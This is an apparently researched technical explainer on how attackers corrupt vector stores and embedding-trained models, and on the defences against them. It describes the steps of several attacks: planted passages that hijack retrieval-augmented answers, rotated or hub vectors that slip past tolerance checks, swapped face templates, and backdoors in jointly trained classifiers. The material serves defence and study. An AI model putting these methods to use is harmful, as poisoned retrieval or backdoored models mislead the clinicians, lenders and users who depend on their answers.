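Combining a template's numbers in groups discards detail that recognition needs. Overlapping groups preserve more of it, but they also help a thief who has stolen the secrets. A template of 512 numbers gives the thief 103 equations without overlap and up to 508 with maximum overlap, which is nearly enough to solve for all 512. Having several protected templates of the same face gives the thief more equations. A thief with the secrets can check whether a photograph matches a template, so the secrets should be stored apart from the templates, such as on the person's own phone.

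### Separating text and deleting vectors

An operator can also keep less data in the vector store. If the hospital keeps the notes in its own database and gives the vector store only vectors and random identifiers, an intruder at the hosting company has to invert the vectors to read the notes. Search remains as accurate but needs one extra lookup. The measure fails if one stolen credential opens both databases or if patient numbers remain in the vector store's metadata.

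When the hospital deletes a note, it should also delete the note's vectors, including those in caches. But many search indexes link each vector to its neighbours, and removing one would break the links, so stores often only mark it as deleted. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a Chroma database. Searches no longer returned them, but the researchers could still read all 500 vectors from the index file. In another test, they matched deleted face embeddings to the right person among 158 people 99% of the time.

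Rebuilding the index removes such vectors from the live store but not from backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors at deletion and then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and left nothing to reconstruct. The method does not protect copies made before the encryption, and it fails if the key survives. They warn that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave the key recoverable on the disk.

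### Which protection works against which intruder

The table covers only intruders who have not broken into the application that holds the keys, because encryption does not protect against those who have.

| Protection | Thief with a stolen disk or backup | Intruder with a login to the store | Host or intruder who watches searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest noise | weak against denoising | weak against denoising | weak against denoising |
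| Differential privacy for each vector | strong, but search stops working | strong, but search stops working | strong, but search stops working |
| Encryption at rest | strong | none | none on a running server |
| Distance-preserving encryption | reveals which records are similar | reveals which records are similar | also reveals which records searches return together |
| EMVP or BNTM | strong | strong | reveals which groups a query targets |
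| Protected face templates | good if the secrets are elsewhere | good if the secrets are elsewhere | good if the server never handles the secrets |
| Text kept elsewhere | thief must invert the vectors | intruder must invert the vectors | intruder must invert the vectors |
| Full deletion | protects deleted records, except in older copies | protects deleted records | protects records deleted before the watching began |

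## How altered embeddings corrupt search results and answers

An intruder who can write to a vector store can change which passages a search returns, and therefore what the language model answers. The cruder method is to plant false text, which a careful reader can recognise. The intruder can also move, add or swap vectors without changing the text, and reviewing the text cannot reveal this.

### Planting false text

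*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a passage written so that the search returns it for that question and a language model that reads it gives the false answer. The simplest version of the passage opens with the question itself, which brings the passage's vector close to the question's, and then asserts the false answer. In one test, with five such passages per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, the attack succeeded for 97% of the questions. The attacker needed a way to add documents, such as editing a Wikipedia page that the system later copies, but no access to the stored texts or the language model.

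Those tests used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer models resist such attacks better, but not reliably. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five attacks of this kind, and all worked less well on leading models than on cheaper ones, though the difference varied widely. For another text attack, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with five planted passages per question. Without a defence, the system endorsed the false answer to 59 of 100 questions in one set and 77 of 100 in another. The best of three defences cut these numbers to 2 and 9.

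Filtering the retrieved text can help. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) discards passages that a second encoder separates from the majority, and passages that open with a near copy of the question. On three sets of questions, the attack's success rate fell from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. An attacker who reworded the question still succeeded 32% of the time on the first set. Having a language model check each passage reduced that to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, so the rates may differ on current systems.

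These filters have something to detect because the false statement is in the text. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several studies in which planted passages led to wrong clinical answers. But if someone plants the sentence "Mrs Larsen tolerates penicillin", a doctor who opens the source can see that it contradicts the rest of her record.

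### Moving a vector

Suppose the vector of the doctor's question about penicillin is 40° from the vector of Mrs Larsen's allergy paragraph and 45° from that of a paragraph about the antibiotics she took last spring. The retrieval margin is the difference between the two angles, 5°. If an intruder turns the antibiotics vector 6° towards the question, its angle falls to 39° and that paragraph ranks first, even though the text of her record is unchanged.

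An operator can check for tampering by re-embedding each paragraph and comparing the result with the stored vector. Because two computers rarely produce exactly the same numbers, the operator has to accept any stored vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least some tolerance τ. An intruder can therefore turn a vector by up to arccos τ, the angle whose cosine is τ, without failing the check.

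Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, worked out how much damage this allows. Call the permitted turn α, the question's angle to the right passage θ_right and its angle to the nearest wrong one θ_rival. Turning a vector by α brings it at most α closer to the question, and turning it straight towards the question achieves that. The rival therefore ends up at θ_rival − α, and it wins if

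θ_rival − α < θ_right

which is the same as

θ_rival − θ_right < arccos τ

Under the margin law, a query is exposed if its retrieval margin is smaller than the angle the checker allows. The operator of a store can calculate the share of exposed queries from unaltered vectors and a log of past queries, without running an attack.

In the example, a τ of 0.99 permits a turn of 8.1°, which lets the antibiotics paragraph move to 36.9° from the question, so the check fails to protect the answer. A τ of 0.999 permits only 2.6°, which leaves the paragraph at 42.4°, still behind the allergy paragraph. But if the intruder also turns the allergy paragraph away from the question by the same amount, it ends up at 42.6°, just behind the antibiotics paragraph. An intruder who can move both vectors can therefore swap the ranking if the two paragraphs' angles to the question differ by less than twice the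 tolerated angle. The published figures count only one moved vector, so they are conservative estimates of what such an intruder can do.

The table shows the percentage of questions about Wikipedia passages that are exposed for two encoders, BGE-M3 and MiniLM. In the last two columns, the attacker knows the target passage and other questions about it, but not how the user will word their question.

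| Tolerance τ | Permitted turn | BGE-M3 | MiniLM | BGE-M3, wording unknown | MiniLM, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.2 | 30.8 |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 44.0 |

The percentages are so high because retrieval margins are small. Half of the questions had a margin below 5.2° with BGE-M3 and below 7.4° with MiniLM. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 allows a rotation of about 8.1°, which is larger than most of these margins.

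The percentages cover only questions for which the search ranked the right passage first before any tampering, which was 78% with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. They also count every case in which a wrong passage could take first place, even one nearly identical in meaning to the right passage. In two of the other collections that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested, much of the exposure at the strictest tolerances came from exact duplicates, and replacing a document with its own copy does no harm.

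Small devices often run encoders with 8-bit arithmetic to save time, which changes the vectors considerably. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, a checker needed a tolerance as loose as 0.904 to accept 99.9% of the honest MiniLM vectors.

### Storage formats that hide changes

A checker also has to allow for the error that compressed storage adds. Besides rounding, stores can use product quantisation, which splits a vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the closest match from a fixed list of typical pieces, called a codebook. Binary storage keeps only whether each number is positive or negative.

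Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance for each format to the largest error they found in vectors that had not been tampered with. The ranges cover five text collections and both encoders.

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Exposed queries |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit rounding | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
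| Binary | 41–47° | 100% |

They then ran the attack on 57,638 financial documents, whose vectors they had compressed by product quantisation in FAISS, a widely used search library. For each of 60 questions, they took a wrong document that ranked between 11th and 60th and altered its stored vector. All 60 altered vectors passed the check, and the wrong document ranked first for 25% of the questions.

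This is far below the 100% exposure in the table, partly because the tasks differ. The margin law determines whether the nearest rival could win, while the attack had to promote a document from further down the ranking using only codebook entries. With 60 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%. Even so, a store can pass its audit and still return the intruder's document first for a substantial share of the targeted questions.

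### What happened to the answers

In a separate test, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the effect on a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi. They added one short note saying that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave it a vector that would place it in the top three results. The note was off-topic, so a vector computed from its text would not have placed it there.

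With a tolerance of 25.3°, the note reached the model for 94 of 100 questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.39. With a stricter tolerance, a τ of 0.999, it reached the model for only two questions, and the share of correct answers was 0.74. The strict tolerance protected far better here than the margin law alone would imply, because the embedding of an unrelated note must be moved much further than that of a close rival.

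The model's refusal rate rose from 0.13 to 0.50, while its share of wrong answers barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11. A refusal is usually safer than a false answer, but a doctor who reads that the record contains no information on allergies may conclude that the patient has none. The test used one small model and one note with an instruction-like message, so other combinations could produce more wrong answers or fewer refusals.

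### Adding vectors at the centre

An intruder can disrupt nearly every search without targeting individual questions. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Black-Hole Attack, which adds vectors in the middle of the stored ones. The middle is almost empty in real collections, and a vector placed there is unusually close to everything else.

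A short calculation shows why. Take a collection of vectors of length 1 whose average is μ, and pick two of them, x and y, at random. Their average squared distance is

1 + 1 − 2|μ|² = 2(1 − |μ|²)

The average squared distance from x to μ is

1 − 2|μ|² + |μ|² = 1 − |μ|²

which is exactly half. If |μ|² is 0.4, for example, two stored vectors are 1.2 apart on average, by squared distance, but a vector at the mean is only 0.6 from each of them.

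But a planted vector can be closer to a question than the average paragraph is and still not be the closest. The question about penicillin is far from most of a hospital's paragraphs but close to the one about Mrs Larsen's allergy, perhaps at a squared distance of 0.5. That paragraph would rank above a planted vector at 0.6. A larger collection is more likely to contain such a close match. In the experiments, a vector at the overall mean had less of an advantage as the collection grew.

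The attack becomes much stronger if the intruder first sorts the vectors into thousands of clusters of similar texts and plants a vector at the centre of each. Suppose a cluster of paragraphs about drug reactions has a mean μ with |μ|² = 0.8. The average squared distance is then 0.4 between two members and 0.2 between a member and the mean. A question that falls among these paragraphs is likely to be closer to the planted vector than to any single paragraph, because the planted vector only has to be closer than the few others in its cluster. With clusters of about 100 vectors, Li and colleagues found that the cluster's mean was the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in more than 74% of cases.

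Adding about 1% more vectors, all at the overall mean, filled roughly 30% of the top-ten results. Li and colleagues report roughly 80% for vectors planted at cluster centres, but their detailed results show that this figure describes HotpotQA, their most vulnerable collection. With exact search and three encoders, these vectors took 68–77% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA, 47–58% on Natural Questions and 30–55% on MS MARCO.

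The study's headline figure of 94.4% is the share of HotpotQA queries with at least one planted vector among the ten results, for the most affected encoder. This criterion is easier to meet, and a single irrelevant passage out of ten may do little harm.

Planting 1% in a store of a million vectors means adding 10,000 entries, which an operator who watches the record count should notice. At 0.1%, the planted vectors still filled 41% of the top ten places on HotpotQA with one encoder, but only 15% on MS MARCO and 17% on Natural Questions.

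The intruder can attach any text to these vectors. A phishing link would attract attention, but harmless text is enough to stop the assistant from finding anything useful. A few thousand copies of the visiting hours could push the allergy paragraph out of the results. When Li and colleagues attacked a question-answering system, the word F1 of its answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a set of harder questions.

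An attacker can corrupt search results without reading the store. Li and colleagues embedded questions from public datasets with the victim's encoder, clustered the embeddings and planted vectors at the cluster centres. The planted vectors filled more than 30% of the top ten places in 10 of 14 collections, and in several collections this method worked better than using the victim's own vectors. It did poorly where the questions and the stored texts resembled each other. The attacker still needs a way to add vectors, such as uploading a public dataset with ready-made embeddings and waiting for organisations to download it.

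### Why the Black-Hole defences failed

Li and colleagues first tried three adjustments that make the vectors less prone to sharing a common centre. None both stopped the attack and kept search useful. The table gives ranges across the three collections. Recall is the share of the correct top ten results that the search still finds after the adjustment.

| Adjustment | Top ten places taken by planted vectors | Recall |
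|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring the vectors | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Looking for the planted vectors worked better, but only when the attacker had built them from the store's own contents. Li and colleagues ran searches with a sample of the stored vectors and removed the records that came up suspiciously often. This cut the planted share of results from 53–77% to 2–7% and preserved about 95% of recall. When the vectors were built from public questions, the share on HotpotQA fell only from 93% to 92%. Such vectors lie near the questions people ask rather than near the stored passages, so searches that start from stored passages seldom find them.

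*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a scanner that the network company Cisco released for free. The scanner also looks for records that come up too often, and checks whether they do so for unrelated topics. In tests with other attacks of this type, the 0.2% of records it ranked as most suspicious included 90% of the planted ones, and the top 0.4% included all of them. In a store with a million records, somebody would still have to inspect 2,000 records to cover the top 0.2%. The scanner can search with real user questions, which should help where Li and colleagues' detector failed, but Habler and colleagues did not test it against vectors built from public questions.

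### Swapping a face template

In face recognition, a single altered vector can let in the wrong person, because the system identifies each person only by a stored vector, called a template. Kim and colleagues, who attacked Amazon's service, treat the match score as the cosine similarity between that template and the one computed from the new picture.

Suppose a staff entrance accepts scores of 0.5 or more. Ms Berg, who is allowed into the pharmacy store, scores 0.8 against her own template. Mr Holt, who is not allowed in, scores 0 against hers and 0.8 against his own. An intruder with write access can replace Ms Berg's stored template with Mr Holt's, or with a blend made by adding the two and scaling the result back to length 1. The blend lies at 45° to both originals, so each person's score falls to about 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57, which the entrance still accepts.

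| Template in Ms Berg's record | Ms Berg's score | Mr Holt's score | Who can enter as Ms Berg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.80 | 0 | Ms Berg |
| Mr Holt's | 0 | 0.80 | Mr Holt |
| A blend of both | 0.57 | 0.57 | both |

If the intruder replaces her template with Mr Holt's, the door opens for Mr Holt and the log records her name. She can't get in, and her complaint would probably expose the tampering. The blended template admits both of them, so neither has a reason to complain. These numbers are invented, and a threshold of 0.6 would reject both people, but the example shows that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the templates are intact.

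If someone replaces a wanted man's template with a stranger's in a system that searches for wanted people, the system misses him and flags the stranger. Staff who trust the match may then detain the stranger, whose face does match the stored template.

A swapped template is easier to detect than a moved text vector if the operator still has the enrolment photographs. Re-embedding Ms Berg's photograph would produce a vector about 90° from Mr Holt's template and about 45° from the blend, so the operator would detect either one even with a loose tolerance. An operator that deleted the photographs to protect privacy has to rely on a backup from before the intrusion or ask people to enrol again.

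### Signatures and what they prove

Vector stores lack built-in checks, so *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes VectorPin, a digital signature for each vector.

When the encoder produces a vector, the embedding service hashes the vector and its source text separately. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The service then signs both hashes and the encoder's name with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check whether the vector, the text or the encoder differs from what the service signed.

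If someone moves Mrs Larsen's allergy vector by even a fraction of a degree, its hash no longer matches. Swapping it with the diet paragraph's vector is also detectable, because each vector is then paired with the wrong text or the wrong signature. Checking a signature therefore needs no tolerance, unlike recomputing the embedding, and does not require running the encoder.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the vector, but not that the vector represents its text. An insider who controls the embedding service, or a thief who steals its key, can sign any vector. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider this case, in which the altered vectors have valid signatures. If someone changes the text before the encoder runs, the service signs an accurate embedding of the altered text.

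Someone can also copy a record, with its text, vector and signature, into another patient's file. VectorPin detects this only if the service chooses to include a record identifier in the signed data. Face templates need this identifier, because the harm comes from attaching a genuine template to the wrong person. Each signature covers only one record, so checking signatures won't show that a record is missing.

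Wanger recommends checking signatures before passing text to the language model, and checking the whole store every night or every hour. Records that fail go into quarantine until somebody embeds them again from the source. This is sensible for a product catalogue, but in a hospital, quarantining the paragraph on a patient's allergies temporarily prevents the assistant from finding it, so the assistant should state that it has withheld part of the record.

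*V3DB* (2026) addresses a different risk, that the company hosting the vector store returns the wrong results. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment to each version of the collection. If a customer challenges a result, the host must prove that the result follows from the committed version, without revealing the other vectors. The proof would not detect vectors that were altered before the host made the commitment.

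### Recomputing vectors and comparing codes

The only way to check whether a stored vector represents its text is to run the encoder on the text again. The safest course is to replace the stored vectors with the new ones, which removes any changes an intruder made to the vectors. But unless someone compares the two sets before discarding the old one, nobody will learn that there was an intruder.

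Requiring the two sets to match exactly would remove the tolerance that the margin law depends on. But none of the ordinary encoder setups that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured gave exactly the same numbers under all conditions. The results changed with the type of processor or the number of texts processed at once.

For compressed stores, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found a method that avoids this problem. The checker recomputes the vector, compresses it in the same way as the store, and compares the resulting codes instead of measuring an angle. Suppose a store rounds each number to the nearest hundredth. If the original computer calculated 0.1234001 and the checker gets 0.1234003, both results become 0.12. Such small differences change the code only when a number lies almost exactly on a rounding boundary. For example, 0.1249999 on one computer becomes 0.12, while 0.1250001 on the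 other becomes 0.13.

In such cases the checker accepts the neighbouring code only if its own number lies within a very narrow band around the boundary. It then overwrites the stored code with its own, so an intruder gains nothing from the exception. With suitable bands, this method accepted every unaltered vector in tests on three types of computer and caught all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS experiment. It works particularly well with the coarse formats that leave almost every query exposed under an angle check, because their codes rarely disagree by accident.

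The method still depends on an unaltered codebook and correct text. If an intruder altered the codebook, the same codes would stand for different vectors. Comparing codes also does not reveal tampering with the search index's links between neighbouring vectors.

Running the encoder on the whole collection takes the most time. Encoding the 57,638 financial documents with the small MiniLM encoder took less than five minutes on a laptop, but larger encoders and collections need far longer. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight passages per second slowed the language model by 23–31%, so it is better to run these checks when nobody is using the assistant.

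### Holding back new entries

Another defence against both planted text and added vectors is to check new entries before users can find them. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on small collections of newsgroup posts, using a checker that was always right but had a backlog.

| Rule for new entries | Median number of times a search returned planted text | When honest entries first became visible |
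|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | at once |
| Visible while waiting for the check | 34 | at once |
| Visible for one second, then hidden until checked | 7 | within 3 milliseconds |
| Hidden until checked | 0 | after 6.3 seconds |

The one-second rule is a compromise for services such as news search, where fresh content matters. Under this rule, legitimate entries can appear, vanish and return, and the typical gap in these tests lasted 5.3 seconds. A hospital can wait six seconds for a new note, so it should keep entries hidden until they pass the check. But if the check requires a person and takes until Monday, the assistant will not have access to an allergy that a doctor recorded on Saturday until then.

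A delay helps only if the check can detect an attack. When Xu and colleagues replaced the perfect checker with a real one, it caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the type they designed it to catch, but only 4 of 64 of a slightly different type. It also rejected 65 of 320 legitimate entries.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, argue that some attacks are impossible to recognise on arrival from their vectors alone. Their attacker adds ten ordinary-looking documents that surround one target question and together take all ten places in the results. In their test, the language model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets. On arrival, the ten documents look like an honest upload on a niche subject. For any filter that sees only the new vectors and a set of reference questions,

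detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

where TV measures how different attacks and honest uploads look to the filter, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If TV is near 0, a filter cannot catch attacks without rejecting honest uploads about as often. The best filter that Pathak and Sharma trained caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

That figure depends on a demanding comparison, in which Pathak and Sharma created honest uploads in the same sparsely covered regions that the attack uses. The filter perfectly separated the attack from honest uploads in the regions where they naturally occur. The limit also does not apply to a person reading the documents, who would almost certainly notice the claim planted in the test, "the correct answer is ZQX-77341".

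The operator can gather more evidence by monitoring searches after documents are added. Documents about a legitimate new subject come up in many people's searches, while planted documents come up almost only for the target question. A detector that used this difference caught every attack at the same false-alarm rate. An attacker could evade it by targeting a popular question or by waiting until the documents no longer count as new.

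An operator that finds altered or planted records must decide how much to remove. Xu and colleagues tested hiding everything from the compromised source, everything from the same upload, or only the affected records. Each option removed all the planted material, but the collateral removal of legitimate records was about 83%, 43% and 0% respectively. The narrowest option is safe only if the operator knows exactly which records the intruder touched, and it often cannot tell this from the logs. Re-embedding from verified text then corrects the moved and swapped vectors that remain, but not a classifier already trained on them.

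## How altered embeddings corrupt retrained models

Training uses stored embeddings to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its decisions. If someone alters the embeddings before training, the model can make errors on new scans or loan applications that nobody has tampered with, and those errors continue after the operator repairs the stored embeddings.

### Why organisations train on stored embeddings

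Training an encoder takes so much data and computing power that many organisations use a ready-made one and train only a classifier head on its embeddings. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes this practice as common in industry where data are limited. A hospital that already stores the embeddings of 2,000 labelled chest scans can train a head on them in minutes. Shops also retrain recommendation models on the embeddings of their customers and products.

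Organisations that hold different facts about the same people but cannot share raw data sometimes train a model together by exchanging embeddings. This is called vertical federated learning, or split learning. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer working with a maker of wearable devices and a health centre. Each partner runs its own encoder and sends the embeddings to the insurer. The insurer joins the vectors end to end, trains a classifier on them and sends back gradients, which each partner uses to adjust its encoder. According to *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese bank WeBank uses this method to assess loans to small businesses.

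### From an altered record to a wrong decision

A classifier head for pneumonia might multiply a scan's vector v by a list of weights w, add a constant b and turn the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · v + b))

Training compares p with the scan's label y, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for a healthy patient. The loss measures how badly they disagree. It is −ln p for a pneumonia scan and −ln(1 − p) for a healthy one. To reduce the loss, training adds a small multiple of

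(y − p) × v

to the weights for each record. If a healthy patient's scan gets a p of 0.05, the loss is about 0.05 and the weights hardly move. Suppose an intruder replaces its vector with one that resembles pneumonia, so that p is 0.95. The loss is now 3.0, and the record pulls on the weights 19 times as hard, assuming the vectors are equally long. It pulls them away from recognising pneumonia. A false label on a genuine vector does the same.

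A simpler classifier shows how far this can move a decision. Suppose each scan is represented by a single number. Healthy scans (class A) centre on 0 and pneumonia scans (class B) on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier puts its boundary at 2, halfway between the two training means, and misses the 2.3% of pneumonia scans that fall below it.

An intruder now moves 10% of the healthy scans' stored vectors from around 0 to around 10. The healthy mean rises to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which moves the boundary to (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. The retrained classifier misses 6.7% of pneumonia cases, almost three times as many as before, even though nobody altered the new patients' scans.

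Relabelling has a weaker effect here. If the intruder relabels pneumonia scans as healthy until they make up 10% of the healthy group, that group's mean rises only to 0.4. The boundary moves to 2.2, and the classifier misses 3.6% of pneumonia scans.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage. With the boundary at 2.5, false alarms among healthy patients fall from 2.3% to 0.6%. If 95% of patients are healthy, overall accuracy rises from 97.7% to 99.1%. A hospital that checks only this figure would conclude that the new model is better.

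### General loss of accuracy

An intruder may only want to make the next model unreliable. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested this on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, using a fixed encoder and a simple classifier head. They calculated 1,500 harmful vectors, equal to 3% of the number of photographs, and added them directly to the training data. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 53.1%. With an encoder that other researchers had trained on a different set of images, it fell from 93.0% to 50.0%.

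An attacker who can only submit images has a much harder task. When the same basic method had to produce images that resembled ordinary photographs, accuracy fell only to 87.2% and 88.6%. A method that worked backwards from the harmful vectors lowered accuracy further, to 75.3% with the first encoder and 59.6% with the second.

Lu and colleagues did not consider adding vectors directly a viable attack because an attacker may lack the necessary access, but someone who can write to a vector store has it. However, the attacker in their study also knew the training data, the model and the training procedure, and any routine test would reveal the drop in accuracy from 90% to 53%.

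Genuine vectors can do as much harm if they are attached to the wrong records. In Tasneem (2026), *Breaking Cross-View Associations*, one of two training partners sorted its vectors into clusters that roughly matched the classes, then replaced those in each cluster with vectors from the most distant one. The shared classifier learned false pairings between the two partners' data. When the attacker sent correct vectors again, the classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits was between 42% and 46%, compared with 88.7% after random swaps. An anomaly detector caught at most 1.5% of the tampering in any of three datasets, because every swapped vector was a normal one.

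### Errors on chosen cases

Other attackers want the model to be wrong about one case and right about everything else. The classic demonstration is feature collision, from Shafahi and colleagues. Their attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a fish, t, for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an altered image x that makes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

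as small as possible, where f is the encoder. The first term brings the image's embedding close to the fish's. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance. A person who checks the training data sees a dog and labels it correctly. Training then has to put this vector on the dog side of the boundary, and the fish's vector, which is right next to it, usually ends up there too.

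Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack with 1,099 target photographs, adding one altered image to about 1,800 training images each time. The attack always succeeded. The boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, yet overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They acknowledge that the set-up helped, because the classifier had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example. When they retrained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 altered images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

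Feature collision alters an input image so that the encoder produces a misleading embedding. An intruder with write access to the stored embeddings could get a similar effect by copying the vector of a fish photograph into the record for a dog photograph. Re-embedding the dog photograph would expose the copied vector, but it would not expose feature collision, because the stored vector does match the altered image.

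Later attacks of this kind require less knowledge of the victim's model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports that the Convex Polytope attack succeeded half the time without access to that model, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

Attacks on recommender systems usually target a chosen product. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) describes PipAttack, which moves a product's embedding towards those of popular products so that the system recommends it more often. *Spattack* (2025) promotes or demotes products for one group of users and has little effect on others, which makes it harder to notice. Both attacks target recommenders that many participants train together, and neither requires breaking into an embedding store.

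### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, which makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. Joint training suits this attack because each partner supplies embeddings both during training and when the model is in use.

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example. Suppose a partner in a joint lending model wants certain applicants to get loans. It cannot see which past applicants the bank approved, but it knows of one who was. To find others, it sends that applicant's embedding in place of another's and checks the gradient it receives. A small gradient suggests that the bank approved both. The partner then adds a fixed pattern to the embeddings of some approved applicants, so that the classifier learns to associate the pattern with approval. After that, the partner can add the pattern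 to the embedding of any applicant it wants approved.

With 1% of the embeddings poisoned, the trigger worked 98.7% of the time on a standard set of photographs divided between two partners. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. With sixteen partners, each supplying a small part of the classifier's input, the success rate fell to 23.6%.

Later tests of the same attack on the same photographs gave very different results. In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 76% with four partners, where Bai and colleagues had reported 98.6%. Zhao and colleagues measured 10% with two partners, which is what random guessing would give with ten classes. They ran nine attacks in the same set-up and found that small differences, such as the depth of the classifier, could change the outcome. The table gives the percentage success rates of four of these attacks. LFBA alters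 the input data, and the other three alter embeddings.

| Data | Random guess | BackSplitVFL | LMP | VILLAIN | LFBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 88 | 92 | 10 | 26 |
| KUHAR, movement data | 6 | 72 | 36 | 0 | 8 |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | 20 | 99 | 58 | 26 | 78 |
| Vehicle | 33 | 88 | 96 | 41 | 95 |
| NUSWIDE | 50 | 82 | 100 | 55 | 98 |

Backdoors through exchanged embeddings are possible, but no attack is reliable everywhere. Zhao and colleagues call all nine attacks impractical, because a partner would not normally know what the classifier predicts or have an example of the outcome it wants. That seems too strong for a bank's suppliers, who can often guess that they are helping to assess loans. *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also shows that gradients can be used in place of labels, although Zhao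 and colleagues found this signal unstable during training. More reassuringly, Zhao and colleagues found that simple statistics on the embeddings separated the effective attacks' poisoned records from clean ones almost perfectly.

### Which attacks alter vectors

This distinction matters after a break-in because re-embedding the data repairs only altered vectors. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) uses the distinction to separate VILLAIN from BadVFL, another backdoor attack on joint training.

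| Attack | What the attacker alters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, direct version | vectors in the training data | general loss of accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues, image version | input images | general loss of accuracy |
| Tasneem | exchanged vectors | general loss of accuracy |
| Feature collision, Shafahi and colleagues | input images | error on a chosen case |
| VILLAIN, Bai and colleagues | exchanged vectors | hidden trigger |
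| BadVFL | input data | hidden trigger |
| Liu and colleagues | exchanged vectors, only after training | errors on chosen cases |

In the attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker behaves honestly during training and replaces embeddings only when the finished model is in use. The model is sound, so retraining it would not stop the attack. An investigator who finds a wrong decision should check the embedding used for it before concluding that the model is faulty.

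### Why restoring the store does not repair the model

A trained model does not look up its training records when it makes a decision. In the pneumonia example, restoring the stored vectors brings the healthy mean back to 0, but the classifier in use keeps its boundary at 2.5 until it is retrained.

Retraining on clean records may not repair a model if it starts from the old weights, as it often does when an organisation updates a model regularly. Ordinary errors tend to fade because clean records on the wrong side of the boundary produce a loss, which moves the boundary back. A trigger can survive because each record changes the weights only along its own vector, by (y − p) × v. If the clean vectors contain nothing resembling the trigger, they never correct the weights that respond to it.

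Studies of larger models report similar problems. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes a backdoor that lasts through many training rounds because honest participants unknowingly build on the manipulated model. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites research in which backdoors in language models survived safety training, and concludes that further training on clean data is not a sufficient remedy. A classifier head takes so little compute to train that its operator can usually avoid the problem by discarding the old weights and training from scratch.

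### Tracing and retraining affected models

The operator first needs the earliest date on which the intruder could have altered the store. Every model trained on the store's contents after that date is suspect, as is any model that started from a suspect model's weights or learned from its predictions. Finding these models is quick if somebody recorded which version of the data each model used. Without such records, the operator has to compare training dates with the dates of the intrusion and may have to treat more models as suspect. Meanwhile, the operator can often use a model from before the intrusion.

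The replacement model needs a clean snapshot of the training data. A backup from before the intrusion is the simplest choice, but it lacks recent records. Re-embedding recent scans recovers their vectors, but somebody must also check their labels against the patient records.

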